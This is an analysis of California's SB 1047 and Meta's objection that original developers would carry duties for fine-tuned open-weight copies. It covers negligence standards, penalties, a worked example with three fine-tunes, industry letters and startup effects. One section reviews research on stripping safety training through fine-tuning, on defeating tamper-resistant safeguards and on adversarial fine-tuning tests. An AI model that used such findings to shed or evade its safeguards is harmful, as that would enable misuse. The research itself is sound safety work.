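The move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" changed what a developer had to show. Under the June text, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but the wording still put the focus on how confident anyone could be in the result.

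Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Calvin describes it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and notes that it is the most common standard in tort law (the law on compensation for harm). A developer that tested its model well but missed a danger no one could have foreseen would have met this standard.

The enrolled text listed four matters for a court to consider:

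- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

None of these alone would have settled a case. The comparison with other companies could have helped or hurt Meta. If most of its competitors kept their models closed, a court might have compared Meta's precautions with safeguards that an open-weight release could not include.

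The $10 million condition protected people who fine-tuned models, mainly against future changes in the FLOP threshold. The privacy committee had given the new state division power to revise that threshold from 2027, because much less fine-tuning might prove enough to make a safe model dangerous. Without a dollar condition, a lower threshold could have made small companies and researchers count as developers. Under the enrolled text, no agency could impose a developer's duties on someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

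The Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance, accredited auditors and received developers' certificates. The August amendments gave three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which would update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. A nine-member board, with one member from the open-source community, would approve the agency's decisions.

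Calvin wrote that without the perjury clause, the revised bill created no new criminal liability. Other laws on giving false documents to a public agency would still have applied.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier than in the June text, and developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. A developer could no longer rely on the exclusion for publicly available information if only a highly trained specialist could have assembled that information from obscure papers.

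The final bill also covered more use inside companies. Foley had pointed out in July that the ban on using dangerous models mentioned only commercial and public use, so it was unclear whether it applied to models used in-house. The enrolled text banned any use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law.

### Who could sue, and for how much

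Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety duties, though victims of an attack kept their rights under other laws. Employees could separately ask a court for protection if a developer punished them for reporting a danger.

For a first violation, the maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For any later violation, it was 30 percent. A developer whose model only just met the $100 million condition therefore faced a maximum of about $10 million, then $30 million. Earlier versions of the bill had based the penalty on the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour, which would usually have been larger.

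Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could obtain this penalty only if the violation occurred in 2026 or later and either caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the level of a critical harm. If a developer carelessly released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a $500 million disaster, and someone then used it to cause $2 million of damage, the developer could still face the penalty.

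The version of 5 June had no such condition for civil penalties. The privacy committee left enforcement for the Assembly Judiciary Committee to rework, so a developer could probably still have faced a penalty without any harm when Sherman wrote his letter. However, the June version allowed injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only after harm or in response to an imminent risk, while the enrolled text listed them without that condition.

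After the August amendments, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release in advance, but would have needed strong evidence. Calvin explains that the amendments relied on existing California law, which already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Consumer Watchdog described the change as a rule that the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after a catastrophe, but the enrolled text contains no such rule.

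The Attorney General could also ask for damages, including punitive damages, and for legal costs. The 10 and 30 percent limits did not apply to these. If a disaster caused $500 million of damage, the damages awarded could have been far larger than the civil penalty.

### An example with three fine-tuned copies

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and Meta released a successor to Llama 3.1 405B in 2026. Meta spent $300 million to train it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and published the weights. The successor is a covered model and Meta is its developer. Three other companies then fine-tune it. One spends $50,000 on computing, another spends $15 million, and a third uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

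Encode Justice, one of SB 1047's sponsors, told the privacy committee that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million. At that rate, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost at least $30 million.

Another estimate starts from the hardware. Assume that a leading AI chip of 2024 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, and that renting one cost between $2 and $3 an hour. In an hour, each chip would perform about 1.4 × 10^18 operations:

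3 × 10^25 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 21 million chip-hours

At those prices, the job would cost roughly $40 million to $60 million. Both methods are rough, but they give figures well above $10 million, so at 2024 prices anyone who met the FLOP condition would almost certainly have met the dollar condition too. The price of a chip-hour would have had to fall to about 50 cents before someone could meet the first condition without meeting the second.

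| Fine-tune | Approximate computing | New covered model? | Who had the developer's duties for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | No | Meta, on the likely reading of the text |
| $15 million | 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Meta |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for $30 million to $60 million | Yes | The company that fine-tuned it |

The $50,000 fine-tune uses about a thousandth of the FLOP threshold. The company that made it has no duties as a developer under the bill, though it could still be prosecuted or sued under other laws. Because of the drafting mistake, Meta could argue that such a cheap copy was not a derivative. It would probably lose, and even if it won, the state could rely on Meta's release of the original model.

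Suppose a criminal uses this copy to attack a power grid and causes $600 million in damage. To hold Meta liable, the Attorney General would have to show that Meta's release materially enabled the attack and that the attack was a critical harm, meaning the model carried it out or gave precise instructions that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found elsewhere.

The case would then depend on what Meta did before it published the weights. If Meta had tested how easily someone could fine-tune the model for cyberattacks, and had taken the precautions a reasonable developer would take, it would not have broken its duty of care. If it had skipped those tests, or published the model even though they revealed an unreasonable risk, it could face a civil penalty of up to $30 million for a first violation and up to $90 million for a later one. The state could also seek damages.

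The $15 million fine-tune is easier to misjudge, because spending more than $10 million was not enough to make someone a developer. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told readers that the law would not apply to them if they spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning such a model and did not train one of their own at a cost of $100 million. That was accurate, apart from some rules for whistleblowers and computing clusters. But a developer's fine-tuning also had to meet the FLOP condition, and at 2024 prices $15 million bought at most about half of the computing needed. Even on the most literal reading of the definition, the modified copy therefore remained a derivative, and Meta kept its duties over it.

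If the Government Operations Agency had lowered the fine-tuning threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP after 2026, the company that spent $15 million would have become the developer, but the company that spent $50,000 would not have, whatever threshold the agency chose.

Under SB 1047, a company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model became the developer of a new covered model. The definitions overlapped at exactly that figure, because a new covered model required an amount "equal to or greater than" the threshold and a derivative required one "not exceeding" it. No one could measure a training run that precisely, and any amount clearly above the threshold avoided the overlap.

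This company would have to write its own safety and security protocol before fine-tuning the model. It would also have to test the result, arrange audits and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. If it published its version, it would have the same duties for other people's smaller modifications of that version as Meta had for modifications of the original.

Meta would no longer have had a developer's duties over the new model, but it would still have been responsible for how carefully it tested and released its own. Its protocol would have had to address whether someone could use Meta's model to create another dangerous covered model. If Meta had ignored an obvious risk of this kind, the Attorney General could have argued that its original release materially enabled the harm.

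## Was Meta right about liability for modified models?

Meta was right that SB 1047 gave the original developer duties over copies it could not see or control, and that these duties burdened open-weight developers more than closed ones. But the bill required reasonable precautions before release. It did not make a developer liable for everything other people did with its model, contrary to what several of Meta's allies claimed. The weight of the duty depends on whether any precaution still works after someone else has modified the model. When Meta wrote to Senator Wiener in June 2024, there was little evidence that any did.

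### The objection at its strongest

In the clearest example, a developer publishes a model's weights, and someone else fine-tunes the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data that the developer never used. An industry coalition described this case in a veto request that the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent to Governor Newsom on 6 September. The coalition wrote that the bill required guarantees from the developer about what such people might do "years, if not decades, down the line".

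The developer in this example does not know about the fine-tuning and could not stop it. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, argued in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. But the developer does control whether to publish the weights, and if it can't limit the risk after that, the safe choice is not to publish them.

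SB 1047 could have deterred Meta from releasing open models even if the courts would eventually have sided with the company. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 newsletter article, points out that big companies and their lawyers are cautious. If one plausible reading of a law carries millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer will plan for that reading. For Meta, that would have meant not publishing models above the bill's threshold. The article warned of a market with stronger closed models and much weaker open ones. Meta moved towards a similar division in 2026, although SB 1047 never became law.

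The legislature's staff shared part of the concern. In *SB 1047* (2024), the analysis for the June hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original training compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. On those figures, responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner only after roughly 20 million times as much fine-tuning as was needed to start changing the model. No state agency could have lowered the threshold before 2027.

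### Did the bill demand a guarantee?

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce extended the objection when the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), she compared the bill to a law requiring the designer of a car engine to certify that nobody could ever use the engine to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The designer would be "automatically liable" for any harm, even if the engine had no defect.

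Wiener replied that the bill did not require a guarantee or impose strict liability, which is liability without fault. He accepted the comparison with engines, but said that the law punishes a person who deliberately crashes a plane and also makes manufacturers follow safety procedures when they design one. He said the goal was to reduce risk, not eliminate it.

The bill's text supports Wiener on this point. The enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required only reasonable care, and even the June version's "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. Under either version, a developer that took proper precautions and still suffered a disaster would have had a defence. The coalition still repeated the engine comparison in September, including the claim about automatic liability.

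One provision, which came closer to what the critics described, barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The rule depended on how dangerous the model was, regardless of how much work the developer had done on it. The coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance of a critical harm.

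In ordinary negligence law it can be. American lawyers often explain the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one in a thousand. It saves $500,000 on average, so a developer could reasonably skip it. Skipping it would be unreasonable if the attack would instead kill 1,000 people. US agencies typically value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the precaution would save more than $10 million on average.

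Courts don't usually do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the real probabilities. But the formula shows why a developer doesn't have to eliminate every risk, and why even a very small chance of mass casualties can justify an expensive precaution.

It is less clear how a court would have treated the decision to publish a model at all. The burden of withholding a model includes the loss to everyone who would have put it to good use. As Understanding AI observes, a model that helps criminals attack computer systems may help defenders even more, and it was hard to predict whether Meta could have used that as a defence. Negligence law generally allows courts to consider the social value of a risky activity. The enrolled bill listed four factors for judging reasonable care, and none mentioned a model's benefits, but the bill did not say the list was exhaustive. Meta had a good argument but could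 not be sure of winning.

### What the bill added to existing law

At the July hearing, Wiener said developers already faced broader liability than his bill would impose. If someone used an AI model to burn down a building, he said, the victims could sue both that person and the developer, even if the model was open source. His bill allowed only the Attorney General to sue.

Wiener (2024) had made the same argument in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He wrote that California's Civil Code already required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing death, injury or property damage. He acknowledged that this area of law was "new and unsettled" and that a developer might or might not lose such a case.

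Legal writers broadly support him on the starting point. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts can hear negligence claims against AI developers without new legislation. The victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away does not change this. Choi traces the idea that open source deserves special protection to an old and discredited rule that charities could not be liable for the harm they caused.

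Product liability is a less certain route for victims. It developed to hold companies liable for selling defective goods, and Ramakrishnan's law review article on AI developers lists open-source release among the activities that may fall outside it. Negligence therefore matters more for open weights, because it concerns careless conduct whether or not anyone sold anything.

A developer also cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts ask what practice was reasonable, which may be stricter than what was common, so voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight. In a 1932 case, tug owners had to pay for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather forecast, even though few tug companies provided such radios at the time.

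The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed Wiener's account in a letter of 2 August. It argued that existing liability was limited because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That argument fits a customer whose software fails, but it applies much less to the disasters in SB 1047. A person injured by a biological weapon has no contract with the company whose model helped to make it, and the injury is not purely financial.

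Meta had a stronger case when it said the bill would create new liability. SB 1047 would have added civil penalties, compulsory audits and court orders that could stop a release. It would also have let the state sue over breaches of the bill's own duties, without needing an injured person to bring a case. Because the bill left existing law in place, a developer could have faced claims from the Attorney General and victims at the same time.

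The bill might even have helped those victims. Under California law, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of injury that resulted. A victim's lawyer could have cited an auditor's published finding that Meta had not followed its own safety protocol.

Joe Patterson, a member of the Judiciary Committee, asked Wiener why the state needed another law if people could already sue. Wiener said the bill defined a specific responsibility to test the model, and that testing would make other lawsuits less likely. He also said the new liability applied only when a developer had failed in its duties and a catastrophe had followed, but the penalties in the enrolled text applied more broadly.

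So Wiener was right that open-weight developers could already be sued, but the bill still added to their legal exposure. In return, it made clearer what a careful developer should do.

### Foreseeable misuse and other people's crimes

Meta's allies argued that the person who misuses a model, rather than its developer, should be liable for the harm. But negligence law can hold more than one party liable for the same harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest made reckless driving foreseeable.

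Courts are more hesitant to hold a company responsible when someone else commits a deliberate crime, but they can still do so if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. An open-weight developer can easily foresee the general danger. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, and Meta encouraged people to fine-tune Llama.

A developer might reply that it could not have predicted exactly how a modified model would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, considers a similar defence for AI agents that act with little supervision. It argues that courts would misplace responsibility if they excused a developer merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. The same reasoning could apply to a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

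In the coalition's example, the weapons data came from the person who fine-tuned the model, so even if the harm was foreseeable, the state would have to show that the original model made a material contribution. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, says judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm without the model. The developer would have a strong defence if the person could have learned just as much by reading the weapons data directly, but a weaker one if the model could turn that data into a workable plan that the person could not have produced alone.

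Meta's exposure would also have fallen as other companies published comparable models. Ion Stoica told the July hearing that three of the six best open models were Chinese. If one of them could have enabled the same harm, Meta could have argued that its own release made no difference. The bill limited a related defence, since information did not count as publicly available merely because another covered model could supply it. But that limit did not apply to models below the compute threshold, which were not covered models, or to the separate requirement that the developer's own conduct cause or materially enable the harm.

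Meta's case is stronger on how the bill divided responsibility. Zhang argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that current liability rules wrongly treat fine-tuning as ordinary use, although it can change what a model can do and how risky it is. On this view, the amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor way to decide who should be responsible, because a small fine-tune on dangerous data may change the risk far more than a huge one on legal contracts.

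Under SB 1047, a biotechnology company could have trained one of Meta's published models on extensive virus data and put the result online without testing it. Meta would still have had a developer's duties for that copy, while the company that created the new risk would have had none. Sherman's phrase "disproportionate obligations" fits this case well.

### Was the burden heavier on open models?

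The bill's safety duties were the same for open and closed models. Andreessen Horowitz complained that this left open models without special protection, and noted that the summer version created an advisory committee on open source whose guidelines could add burdens but not remove any. Wiener argued that one rule favoured open developers, because it did not require them to be able to shut down copies they had given away.

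In practice, the duty to prevent critical harm was harder for open-weight developers to meet. A closed developer could count its monitoring and filters towards reasonable care, while an open-weight developer had to rely on what it did before publication. The duty to protect weights from theft was probably more demanding for closed developers, because their other safeguards would be useless if someone stole the model, but that does not offset the open-weight developers' disadvantage.

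Some of the bill's supporters thought it should work this way. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the group behind one of the bill's sponsors, believed that powerful AI probably threatened human survival. Someone with that view would not want companies to publish the most powerful models. But Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, a startup investor, that his goal was "not to shut down open source".

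A law based on risk will always be stricter on riskier ways of releasing a product, and that alone does not make it unfair. If a model would be dangerous without safeguards, and anyone can remove them, publishing the weights is riskier than offering the model through an API. The fairness objection is stronger for models whose dangers are uncertain. Understanding AI compares them to trucks, which criminals can turn into bombs. A truck manufacturer could never rule this out, and banning trucks would be absurd.

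SB 1047 did not require such a promise, but it gave companies little guidance on how much risk was acceptable. This would have mattered less if open-weight developers had a safeguard that others could not easily remove.

### Can a safeguard survive fine-tuning?

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The dangerous knowledge usually remains in the weights, which is one reason further training can undo the refusals. Researchers were looking for more durable methods in 2024, and in August Tamirisa, Hendrycks and colleagues published one in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained models against simulated fine-tuning so that later fine-tuning would be less effective at removing the safeguards.

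That December, Qi and colleagues tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the attack could defeat protections that had seemed to work. They also warned that such defences are very hard to evaluate and easy to make look stronger than they are. A safeguard that passed one set of tests would therefore have been weak evidence that its developer had taken reasonable care.

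A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data stripped of material that could help someone make biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small AI model checked many of them more closely. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the total training compute.

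The researchers then did what the coalition had described and fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, using up to 300 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods added after training. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

This is the best evidence that a developer can take a useful precaution before it publishes a model, and it suggests that the precaution can be affordable. For a model that cost $300 million to train, 1 percent of the compute would cost $3 million.

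The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. A developer can't stop people from supplying knowledge that it removed from the training data. The models were also tiny compared with those SB 1047 covered, and a larger model might work out more of the missing information from the ordinary science it had learned.

Filtering may be less useful against cyberattacks. Attackers need many of the same skills as good programmers and security engineers, so removing the relevant data could make the model much worse at legitimate work.

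The amount of fine-tuning in the experiment was also small by the standards of the bill. O'Brien's team trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, so the largest attack added only about a twentieth of 1 percent. By the usual rule of thumb, it used

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The bill's fine-tuning threshold was more than two million times the amount tested in the experiment. Most people who want to misuse a model could not afford anything close to that threshold, so the experiment is relevant to realistic attacks. But it does not show that a safeguard could withstand fine-tuning up to the bill's threshold.

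A developer can also find out how dangerous a modified model might become by trying to make it dangerous. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared it with other models. The fine-tuned model remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level in both areas. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with existing open models.

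This kind of test helps the developer decide whether to publish a model, a decision SB 1047 required, but it does not make the model safer. A company that had tested carefully would have had good evidence of reasonable care, although OpenAI was judging its own model and someone might later find a more effective way to modify it.

The extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open in 2026 helps protect ordinary users, but it doesn't solve the problem of people who deliberately train the model to behave differently.

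None of this research had appeared when Sherman wrote his letter, so he could fairly say that the industry had no proven way to protect a model against later changes. That would be harder to say now, at least about biological weapons. The standard of reasonable care allows for such progress, so a precaution that was experimental in 2024 could come to be expected of every careful developer.

### Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

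Others shared Meta's worry about modified models. On 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a joint letter about the effect on open source. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs a website where people share them. They had little reason to protect Meta's position. In its separate *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that month, Mozilla said it had fought big technology companies for more than 25 years and feared the bill would concentrate AI even more in their hands.

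The three organisations supported regulation but thought it should divide responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This comparison is weak because a kidnapper could easily write the note by hand, whereas SB 1047 dealt with disasters that a model had materially helped to cause.

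The organisations' more specific criticism was better. The bill required developers to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that derivative models were safe, but nobody can test every version of a model that other people might make. They doubted that a developer acting in good faith could meet this requirement, and asked Wiener to define reasonable assurance more clearly.

The amendments a week later met some of these requests. They replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, and instead of naming tests that would be sufficient, developers needed a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. The organisations had also asked for a broader definition of open-source AI, but the final bill did not define the term. The amendments did not make the deeper change the organisations wanted, because the original developer kept its duties over most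 modified copies.

Representative Zoe Lofgren raised the same concern in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, writing that holding the original developer liable for misuse would make large companies less willing to share their models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She and seven other California Democrats in Congress then asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the critics in *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. He left out the additional compute requirement. More importantly, the critics were mainly worried about cheap modifications by strangers, for which the original developer remained responsible. Gandhi's stronger argument was that the bill required only reasonable care and that leading companies had already promised to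 test their models.

Other opponents would not have accepted any version of the duty, whatever the standard of care. In a joint letter to Newsom after the August amendments, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated "model development instead of misuse". Mozilla and its partners, by contrast, asked for a fairer division of duties, which would allow some duties on the original developer.

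### How the objection fares against each text

Sherman's letter addressed the June version of the bill, but the legislature passed the August version. The changes affect some parts of the objection more than others.

| Part of the objection | June text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot control downloaded copies | Right | Right |
| Developers would be liable for any harm by a modified copy | Wrong, though the text was easier to misread | Wrong |
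| Developers could not know how to satisfy the standard | Strong | Weaker, because the standard was a familiar one |
| The bill created new liability | Right | Right, but penalties required harm or an imminent risk |
| The burden was heavier on open models | Right | Right |
| The safest course was not to publish | Plausible for any covered model | Most convincing for models with serious or uncertain dangers |

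Meta's argument was strongest against the June requirement for tests that could provide reasonable assurance about derivatives. There was no good evidence at the time that safeguards would survive fine-tuning, and the bill's committee doubted that developers could protect a model up to the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz noticed a smaller flaw in the June text, whose definition of a full shutdown referred to "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it. Wiener had always said that the shutdown duty ended when a copy left the developer's control, and the August text made this explicit.

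Under the bill as it stood in August, an open-weight developer could have defended itself by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly, tried to modify it as an attacker would, and used the best safeguards available. This greatly weakened the claim that publishing a large model meant accepting unlimited liability. But the bill still placed no responsibility on people who made smaller modifications, and Meta still did not know how much risk a court would consider reasonable.

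The bill required developers to reassess their safeguards every year, but Meta could not have recalled a model's published weights if someone discovered a new way to make the model dangerous. Under a negligence standard, the original release would not be careless if Meta could not reasonably have anticipated that discovery. But Meta might have to prove this after a disaster, when the danger would look much more obvious than it had before release.

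## Did Meta's other objections fit the bill, and did they sink it?

Meta's other objections held up less well than its complaint about modified models. Sherman was right that there was no agreed way to test for catastrophic risks, but the bill did not require developers to pass any particular test. Startups could have lost out if Meta stopped publishing its largest models, though almost none of them would have had duties under the bill. Neither side had much evidence on whether companies would leave California. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he shared Meta's doubts about the state of the science but did not mention open models.

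### Were there any tests to run?

Sherman's letter said there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing in the bill, which was nearly true. A week later Dan Hendrycks told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that he had helped create one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, according to the CalMatters transcript. It is a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and hacking, and it measures knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous ability. A high score does not prove that a model could help someone build a weapon, and nobody had agreed on a score that would make a release unreasonable.

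Sherman's phrase "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" did not fit SB 1047, which let each developer write its own protocol and choose its own tests, and did not set a passing score. Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee in June that developers would have to consider the state's guidance, along with federal guidance, but would not have to comply with it.

The June text had a narrower problem, which Anthropic described better than Meta did. It required developers to name their tests before training began. In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that training can last for months, so a company can't realistically list every later test in full beforehand. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product. Wiener's August amendments let developers record their specific tests before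 release instead.

Meta had also promised to do much of this testing anyway. On 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate passed SB 1047, 16 companies made safety promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Meta among them. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models at every stage, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, explain how they would stay below them and keep investing in evaluation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. That promise went further in one way than SB 1047, which restricted the use and release of a dangerous model but still allowed a developer to train it.

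Wiener used the promise against his opponents at the July hearing. He said Meta, the biggest open-source developer he knew of, had publicly committed to this testing. Committee member Damon Connolly then asked the opposition witnesses whether they were comfortable relying on voluntary commitments to prevent catastrophes. Ion Stoica replied that the risks and the tests were both hypothetical. He wanted the state to pay for research and publish good benchmarks, which companies would then use because of public pressure. He said nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener answered that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s.

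The Seoul promise is good evidence against anyone who called the testing impossible, but weaker evidence against Sherman, who objected to a legal mandate. Under the Seoul terms, Meta would set its own thresholds, and no court could penalise it for choosing poor tests. A company can sincerely promise to try an immature method and still not want an attorney general to judge the result. Anthropic had the same worry and proposed letting companies experiment with their protocols and holding them responsible if a bad one contributed to a catastrophe. None of the published quotations from Sherman's letter proposes an alternative.

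In May, in a letter published by SIIA, a coalition of industry groups asked California legislators to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, "complete its work first". The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released draft guidance on 26 July, a month after Sherman wrote. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) concentrates on the "initial developers" of models, as TechFreedom (2024), a technology think tank, observed in its comments. So the federal guidance, although voluntary, also started with the company that trained the model.

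The two sides disagreed about whether the guidance existed. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote on 7 August that SB 1047 would make companies follow NIST guidance "which does not yet exist". She and seven other House Democrats repeated the claim in their letter to Newsom on 15 August. Gandhi replied that NIST had released guidance in July and that the bill did not make it compulsory. He was right on both points, but a draft list of good practices is far from a reliable test for critical harm. SIIA asked the institute to label some of its recommendations "aspirational" because there was little technical guidance on measuring the risk of misuse.

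NIST published a second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* still describes the practices as voluntary. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) calls the draft an active initiative as of August 2025. California would have had to wait more than a year for NIST to finish.

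Companies' own methods have advanced faster. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested them by trying to make them dangerous, which is close to what SB 1047 would have expected of Meta. But OpenAI judged the result against its own risk levels, so the gap Sherman described has narrowed but not closed.

### What would small firms have lost?

The $100 million condition kept almost every startup out of the bill. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the thresholds would largely exempt "smaller players". More than 130 startup founders still signed a letter, circulated by Y Combinator, which said the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup reports that the letter also warned of jail for developers who failed to anticipate misuse. That claim came from the perjury clause, which punished developers for lying to the state about a model, not for failing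 to foresee how criminals might use it.

The weather forecaster who testified in June worried that his firm might spend $100 million on training over its lifetime. Even then, the bill would probably not have covered the firm, because the $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. Ten models at $10 million each would not have met it.

Sherman had a point about startups that build on other companies' models. Lofgren likewise wrote in her August letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that smaller companies had advanced models because bigger companies had made them available. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) tried to quantify the issue in a letter to Newsom, saying that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits. But that figure covers all kinds of AI, including paid services from companies that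 have never published a model. It does not show how many firms relied on open weights, or how many of those needed a model above the bill's threshold.

Startups would have kept the models they already had. Llama 3.1 405B was below the threshold, and Meta could not have taken back the copies people had downloaded. Startups would have lost out later if Meta had trained a larger model and decided not to publish it. Many could then have paid for access to that model or a competitor's. This would have been harder for firms that keep sensitive data on their own machines or need to alter a model's weights extensively.

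Lofgren also feared that developers would have to add kill switches, and she thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could turn off. The shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies, so her concern applied only to models running on a developer's servers. Startups that use those models already depend on the developer to keep them running. If anything, the shutdown duty made downloadable models more attractive to startups.

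Her better evidence was a federal report from July 2024, in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the government should not restrict open-weight models "at this time" and should monitor them for new risks. This was a serious argument against banning open release, but SB 1047 contained no such ban. The report was less useful for deciding what precautions a developer should take with much larger models that nobody had built yet.

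Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also warned, in a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, that if only a few large companies had to comply with the law, they might gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect themselves from competition. Wiener planned to counter the power of large companies with CalCompute, a public computing service for startups and researchers. The two representatives liked the idea but said its funding was unclear. Even with funding, a startup would have had to train a model on CalCompute, which is much harder than downloading one from Meta.

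The indirect harm was plausible, but nobody had measured it. It also depended on whether Meta chose to release its models openly. In 2026 the company kept its strongest models closed even though SB 1047 had not become law, and startups that had counted on downloading them had to adjust.

### Would companies have left California?

Sherman wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". In a story carried by ThePrint, Reuters also reported Meta as saying that the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development and deployment. The Markup quotes almost the same words from Google's letter, so Reuters may have merged the two companies' statements.

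Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce worried that developers would choose "states next door" without such rules. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring", because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. He told the July hearing that a company that moved to Miami would escape the law only if it also stopped doing business in California.

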